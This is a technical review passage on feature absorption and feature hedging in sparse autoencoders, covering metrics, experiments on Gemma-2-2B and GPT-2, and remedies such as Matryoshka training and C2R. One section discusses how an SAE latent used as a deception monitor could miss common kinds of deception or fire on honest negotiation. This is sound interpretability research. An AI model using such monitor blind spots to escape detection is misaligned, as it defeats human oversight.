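In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026; not the *HiPACE* team) repeated the first-letter task on 36 SAEBench SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They counted absorption only when the main latents were inactive and another latent supplied at least 40% of the projection. In TopK SAEs of width 65,000, the average absorption rate was 22–32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. The rate was at most 2.4% in every TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more.

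A low absorption rate can mean that an SAE represents a concept well or that it barely represents it at all, so the rate is hard to interpret without recall. The absorption rate of ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, never exceeded 7.8%. But in those with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens. These SAEs had no real latent for the letter, and no other latent took over the tokens that the main latents missed.

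Many misses are also not caused by absorption. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the most specific latent that still fired on at least 70% of the letter's training tokens. Across all the SAEs, only 19% of the tokens that these latents missed were absorbed. Some of the rest were words whose first letter the model encodes weakly. For example, the main latents missed 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" that the probe classified correctly, and only one of them was absorbed. But absorption explained 50–71% of the misses in the wider TopK SAEs with an L0 of 80 or less, where it is common.

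One example complicates the parent-and-child picture. In a TopK SAE of width 4,000, latent 3477 is the main latent for S and misses 682 test tokens, of which 486 are absorbed. Latent 2108 alone absorbs 306 of those, including "stasis" and "STOR". But only 56% of the tokens on which latent 2108 fires start with S. The others contain "st" elsewhere, as in "isStatic" and "RestController", so the latent seems to detect the letters "st" wherever they occur.

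Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. As support, they report that none of 7,067 absorbing latents fires mainly on tokens where its main latent fires. This is weak evidence, because under absorption the main latent does not fire where the absorbing latent does, even if the underlying features form a perfect hierarchy. Better evidence is that, in the SAEs with the most absorption, about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire do not start with the letter. The relationship was much tighter in the toy models, where the child feature appeared without its parent at most 5% of the time.

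Many of the main latents also fire on tokens with the letter in second place, so "the letter near the start" describes them better than "starts with the letter". Some apparent misses may therefore occur because the label researchers chose differs from the feature the model uses.

### Is the projection measure too generous?

SAEBench dropped the ablation step, so its metric gives no evidence that the model uses what the absorbing latent supplies. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, the blogger kubadvorak tested whether this matters for a different property, capitalization. A projection measure that checks for one dominant latent gave an absorption rate of 0.12, compared with 0.03 when a random direction replaced the probe. The ablation measure gave zero on all 727 candidate tokens in Gemma-2-2B and all 273 in Gemma-2-9B.

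This could mean that the projection measure gives false positives. Alternatively, the model may make little use of capitalization in the task, in which case ablation would find nothing even if one latent had taken over another's direction. The blogger calls the effect small and acknowledges that the evidence comes from a single property. Still, the random-direction result shows that a small positive rate can arise by chance.

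Nobody has settled how noisy the SAEBench absorption score is, either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench tests and found that two should not be used to evaluate SAEs. The audit left out absorption on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific fault rather than measuring general quality. That distinction is fair, but researchers do compare SAEs by their absorption scores, and the audit does not estimate how large a difference must be to be reliable.

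### Looking for absorption without a probe

All of these measures need a labelled concept, which limits them to properties that researchers already know to look for. The probe may not be necessary, though every token still needs a label. Zhang and colleagues counted a token as absorbed if no main latent fired on it but another latent did, provided that at least half of that latent's training tokens had the right first letter. Across TopK SAEs, this count correlated with the probe-based rate at 0.975. The correlation rose to 0.993 when they also chose the main latents without the probe, by comparing each latent's average activation on tokens that start with the letter and on tokens that don't.

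*Looking for feature absorption automatically* (2025) describes an attempt to remove the need for labels as well. If a "short" latent has absorbed "starts with S", then it and the general S latent should affect later layers similarly but never fire on the same token. The project searched for such pairs in a Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma-2-2B. It ablated latents in this SAE, recorded how the latents of a second SAE on a later layer changed, and compared those changes by cosine similarity.

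The search failed because the scores formed no distinct groups that would separate absorbed pairs from the rest, and pairs that looked like absorption turned up at both ends of the range. Some high-scoring pairs seemed unrelated, and others had not fired together in about a million prompts but did when someone wrote a suitable one. Latents for single tokens are another problem, because "Barack" and "Obama" latents would never fire on the same token and would have similar effects, even though neither has absorbed the other.

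In theory, the method also fails if the second SAE has absorbed the same features in the same way. Ablating the "short" latent then changes only the second SAE's "short" latent, and ablating the general S latent changes only the second SAE's general S latent. The two ablations appear to have no effect in common, so the search misses the pair it was meant to find.

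## Whether absorption makes sparse autoencoders unreliable

*A is for Absorption* makes a claim much broader than its spelling experiments: researchers cannot rely on a latent to fire whenever the concept it seems to track is present. The argument has three premises:

1. A latent's dashboard does not reveal the cases it misses, so finding them takes labelled data.
2. Absorption arises from hierarchies, which are common among concepts of every kind.
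3. Choosing a different width or L0 does not get rid of it.

If all of this is right, a latent that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on some kinds of deception without anyone noticing. Circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour, would also be larger than researchers hope. If dozens of word-specific latents each carry the "starts with S" direction, a complete account of spelling has to include them all.

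### Labels and the deception detector

The need for labels is the best supported of these premises, since the attempt to automate the search for absorbed pairs failed. But a researcher could get a fair estimate of a latent's recall from a few hundred labelled examples, without a complete list of deceptive sentences.

But the same examples could train a linear probe. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites work by Subhash Kantamneni and co-workers in which probes detected concepts better than SAEs did, even with very few training examples. SAEs are most useful for concepts that nobody has thought to label, but missed cases are hardest to find for those concepts.

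In theory, a specific latent can take over from a general one only if the SAE has a latent for the special case. A deception latent would therefore be more likely to miss a common, recognisable kind of deception, such as fake invoices, than a rare one. The "fake invoice" latent would fire instead, so someone watching both latents would still see the warning, and absorption is most dangerous for a monitor that relies on a single latent. These predictions are extrapolated from toy models and spelling, not measured on deception.

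### Evidence beyond spelling

The theory predicts absorption wherever a common feature regularly accompanies rarer ones, and researchers have now found it in kinds of concept other than spelling. The early objection that spelling is an unusual task is therefore much weaker.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" latent fired instead. The gap appeared in the SAE with room for a more specific latent, as the theory predicts, but this is one chosen example from a very small model.

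*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Seyed Arshan Dalili and Mehrdad Mahdavi, offers evidence from a broader range of concepts. They tested ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals, on natural text in GPT-2 small. They measured absorption much as for first letters, with a probe that detects any member of the family. At an L0 of 120, mean absorption was 53% in TopK SAEs and 55% in BatchTopK SAEs. The full absorption rates, which count only tokens on which the main latents do not activate, were 25% and 30%.

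These rates are high enough to matter for anyone using a single latent as a detector, but they are imprecise, since the TopK mean had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across three training runs. Hierarchy may also not be the only cause. Days and months form rings in activation space, so a family can occupy several dimensions, and an SAE may cover the ring with several latents that each respond to one part of it. Dalili and Mahdavi regard this mismatch between one-dimensional latents and multi-dimensional features as a separate cause of splitting.

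Absorption also varies greatly between models. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an absorption score of 0.147 for a BatchTopK SAE on Llama-3-8B but only 0.007 for one on Qwen3-8B, at the same layer number and L0. Without recall figures, it is unclear whether the Qwen SAE represents first letters well or hardly at all.

### Width and sparsity

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. Absorption worsened with width in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. A narrower SAE therefore has less absorption, but it also has fewer latents for specific concepts, and researchers often train wide SAEs to get those latents.

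Raising L0 generally reduced absorption in their tests. By the stricter count in the first-letter experiments, absorption almost disappeared from TopK SAEs once L0 reached 160. So, contrary to the third premise, changing the sparsity can nearly remove the problem, but each token is then described by more latents. Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often makes latents easier for people to interpret, and they recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across tasks.

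### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training objective instead. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is a single SAE whose first latents must also reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Their main version has 65,536 latents and five nested levels, consisting of the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. If $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

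$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert a - \hat a_m \rVert_2^2,$$

with the sum running over the five sizes. BatchTopK keeps the latents sparse.

The earlier parent-and-child example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose that the inner level contains the parent's latent but not the child's. When both features are present, a parent latent with absorption $\delta$ supplies only $(1-\delta)f_1$. The full SAE can make up the difference with the child's latent, but the inner level cannot, so its squared error rises from 1 to $1+\delta^2$. With an L1 penalty $\lambda$ at both levels, the part of the average loss that depends on $\delta$ is

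$$p_{11}(\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta),$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. For a small penalty such as 0.01, almost no absorption remains, whereas an ordinary SAE would move all the way to $\delta = 1$. The protection depends on the two latents being in different levels. If both are among the first 2,048, the child's latent can still cover for the parent's at every level.

On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE, which is relevant to the concern about circuit size. In the TinyStories model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent that covered female names without gaps, as well as separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

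The Matryoshka SAE had modest drawbacks. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the language model, its predictions worsened by about the same amount with either SAE at higher values of L0. They conclude that absorption and related faults are "not fundamental limitations" of SAEs and come from a short-sighted training objective.

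They also want a single SAE that represents both general and specific concepts. The usual alternative is to train SAEs of several widths and evaluate each one. This takes a lot of compute, and the researcher must then choose between decompositions that the summary post on absorption treats as equally valid.

The results of Dalili and Mahdavi are a warning against treating the Gemma result as general. Their SAEs on GPT-2 small had 24,576 latents, and the table gives mean absorption as a percentage:

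| L0 | First letters, BatchTopK | First letters, Matryoshka | Families, BatchTopK | Families, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9.1 | 17.9 | 48.8 | 32.0 |
| 120 | 25.3 | 37.5 | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| 240 | 32.4 | 52.1 | 65.9 | 59.4 |

Matryoshka training helped with concept families but made first-letter absorption worse. Absorption also rose with L0, the opposite of the pattern on Gemma-2-2B. One possible reason is the model's small size. Karvonen and colleagues found that their tests of labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M, another small model, and suggested that such models represent spelling and similar concepts less robustly. The scoring rule may also be a reason, since Dalili and Mahdavi counted only absorbing latents that aligned with the probe and together supplied at least 40% of its direction.

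### Feature hedging

The objection in *Feature Hedging* goes to the method itself. The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are very narrow SAEs, and narrow SAEs have a different fault. When an SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own, it lowers its reconstruction error by mixing parts of correlated features into the latents it has. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging and contrast it with absorption:

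| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for accurate reconstruction |
| Effect of greater width | Gets worse | Gets milder |
| Encoder and decoder | Change in different ways | Change in the same way |
| Which features have latents | Both | Only one |
| Relation between the features | Hierarchy | Any correlation |

A single latent is enough to show the effect. Let the parent occur alone in 20% of inputs and with its child in 5%, as in the earlier toy model. Suppose the latent fires at 1 whenever the parent is present and writes $f_1 + c f_2$. Its average squared error is

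$$0.20\,c^2 + 0.05\,(1-c)^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = 0.2$, not at the correct value of 0. When Chanin and colleagues trained such an SAE, the child's share of the latent was about a quarter of the parent's, in both the encoder and the decoder. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the child never occurs without the parent and so never makes the latent fire on additional inputs. If two features tend to avoid each other, the latent instead takes on a negative amount of the missing one.

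To look for hedging in language-model SAEs, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it on 250 million tokens. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same tokens. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents represent, their decoder directions should lose those parts. Absorption would not produce this change, because it does not change the general latent's decoder. Hedging was much stronger at widths of 4,096 and below, but still above the level expected by chance at 65,536, the largest width they tested.

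In one case, a newly added latent fired on the code that links a web page to its stylesheet. The old latent that lost the most of the new direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in such links. A wide SAE would be expected to show absorption in a general-and-specific pair like this.

Hedging would cause different mistakes in a monitor than absorption would. In a strict hierarchy, a hedged parent latent still fires on every case of the parent feature. But if a deception latent also contained part of a correlated feature, such as negotiation, it could fire on honest negotiations.

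Absorption adds a negative amount of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while hedging adds a positive amount. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by giving each level of the Matryoshka loss its own weight $\beta_m$. A weight of 0 on all the inner levels gives an ordinary SAE, which has absorption, and a very large weight on them causes hedging. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level recovered the features almost perfectly.

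On Gemma-2-2B, they used five levels and set each level's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. With a multiple of about 0.75, the smallest level has a weight of 0.32 and the full SAE a weight of 1. This SAE did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting, on probing with few latents and on one test of how well latents isolate concepts, and its absorption stayed low. Larger multiples scored better on a closely related isolation test, and the team could not explain why. They expect both faults to remain, because one weight per level cannot suit every pair of features.

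Hedging weakens the claim that Matryoshka training solves the problem, but it does not make the tradeoff a bad one. Karvonen and colleagues tested how well SAEs separate a person's gender from their profession by training a classifier on biased data and then switching off a small group of gender latents. Matryoshka SAEs did best on Gemma-2-2B in the usual range of L0, and they generally improved with width, while most other designs got worse.

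### Remedies from 2026

Jin and colleagues proposed C²R, a penalty that can be added to other SAE designs. It pairs each latent with the latent whose decoder direction is most similar. It then measures how strongly each of the two fires across a whole batch of tokens by taking the square root of its summed squared activations. The penalty adds the two results and multiplies the sum by the squared cosine similarity of the decoder directions, so it does not penalize unrelated latents.

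Measuring sparsity across a batch reverses the incentive for full absorption. If 20 tokens have only the parent feature and 5 have both features, all at strength 1, separate latents give a sum of $\sqrt{25}+\sqrt{5}$, or about 7.24. Full absorption with unit-length decoder vectors raises it to $\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{10}$, or about 7.63. Full absorption would lower an L1 penalty, as in the earlier calculation.

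Partial absorption is harder to rule out, because the sum falls to about 7.07 when the child's latent takes over a third of the parent's direction. The theoretical guarantee therefore covers only pairs whose absorption exceeds a threshold, as it did in 88% of the pairs Jin and colleagues examined. The similarity weighting also pushes the two decoder directions toward right angles, where the penalty vanishes.

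Across five training runs on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 100, C²R had an average absorption score of 0.066, compared with 0.191 for BatchTopK and 0.036 for Matryoshka. It preserved the model's output slightly better than Matryoshka did, and Jin and colleagues describe the extra training time as negligible. Much of the benefit may come from discouraging similar decoder directions, because OrtSAE, an earlier method that does only this, scored 0.082, and its confidence interval overlaps with C²R's. C²R could suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

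In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) changed the training text instead. They replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." before running the language model, hoping to break up co-occurrence patterns that encourage absorption. They added this masking to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents and measured absorption with a score that is higher when there is less of it. On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 20, the score rose from 90.8 to 94.6, with almost no change in variance explained. At an L0 of 80 it fell from 99.0 to 97.3, and at 160 it fell slightly.

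The explanation for the gain is incomplete. Replacing neighbouring words can separate features that tend to occur in the same passage, but every "short" token still starts with S, so the hierarchy behind first-letter absorption remains after masking.

To reduce absorption, Dalili and Mahdavi replace single latents with small groups that switch on together, so that one group can represent a whole family of concepts, such as the months. With groups of six, mean absorption for concept families fell to 23.9% and full absorption to 10.9%. Part of this gain comes from treating six directions as one unit, and the mean was 43.4% with groups of two. But first-letter absorption also fell, to 11.3%, even though that test scored each latent separately. The SAE preserved 98.7% of the language model's performance, compared with 99.6–99.7% for the ordinary designs, and an AI judge found the groups somewhat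 harder to describe than single latents.

Reducing absorption has not yet made SAEs as dependable as probes. Narayanaswamy and colleagues cite a March 2025 report in which Lewis Smith and co-workers found that probes trained on SAE latents generalised poorly to new kinds of data and did worse than probes trained directly on the model's activations. Masking improved the average result on eight such datasets by 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B and 1.5% for Pythia-160M, but probes on the original activations still did better.
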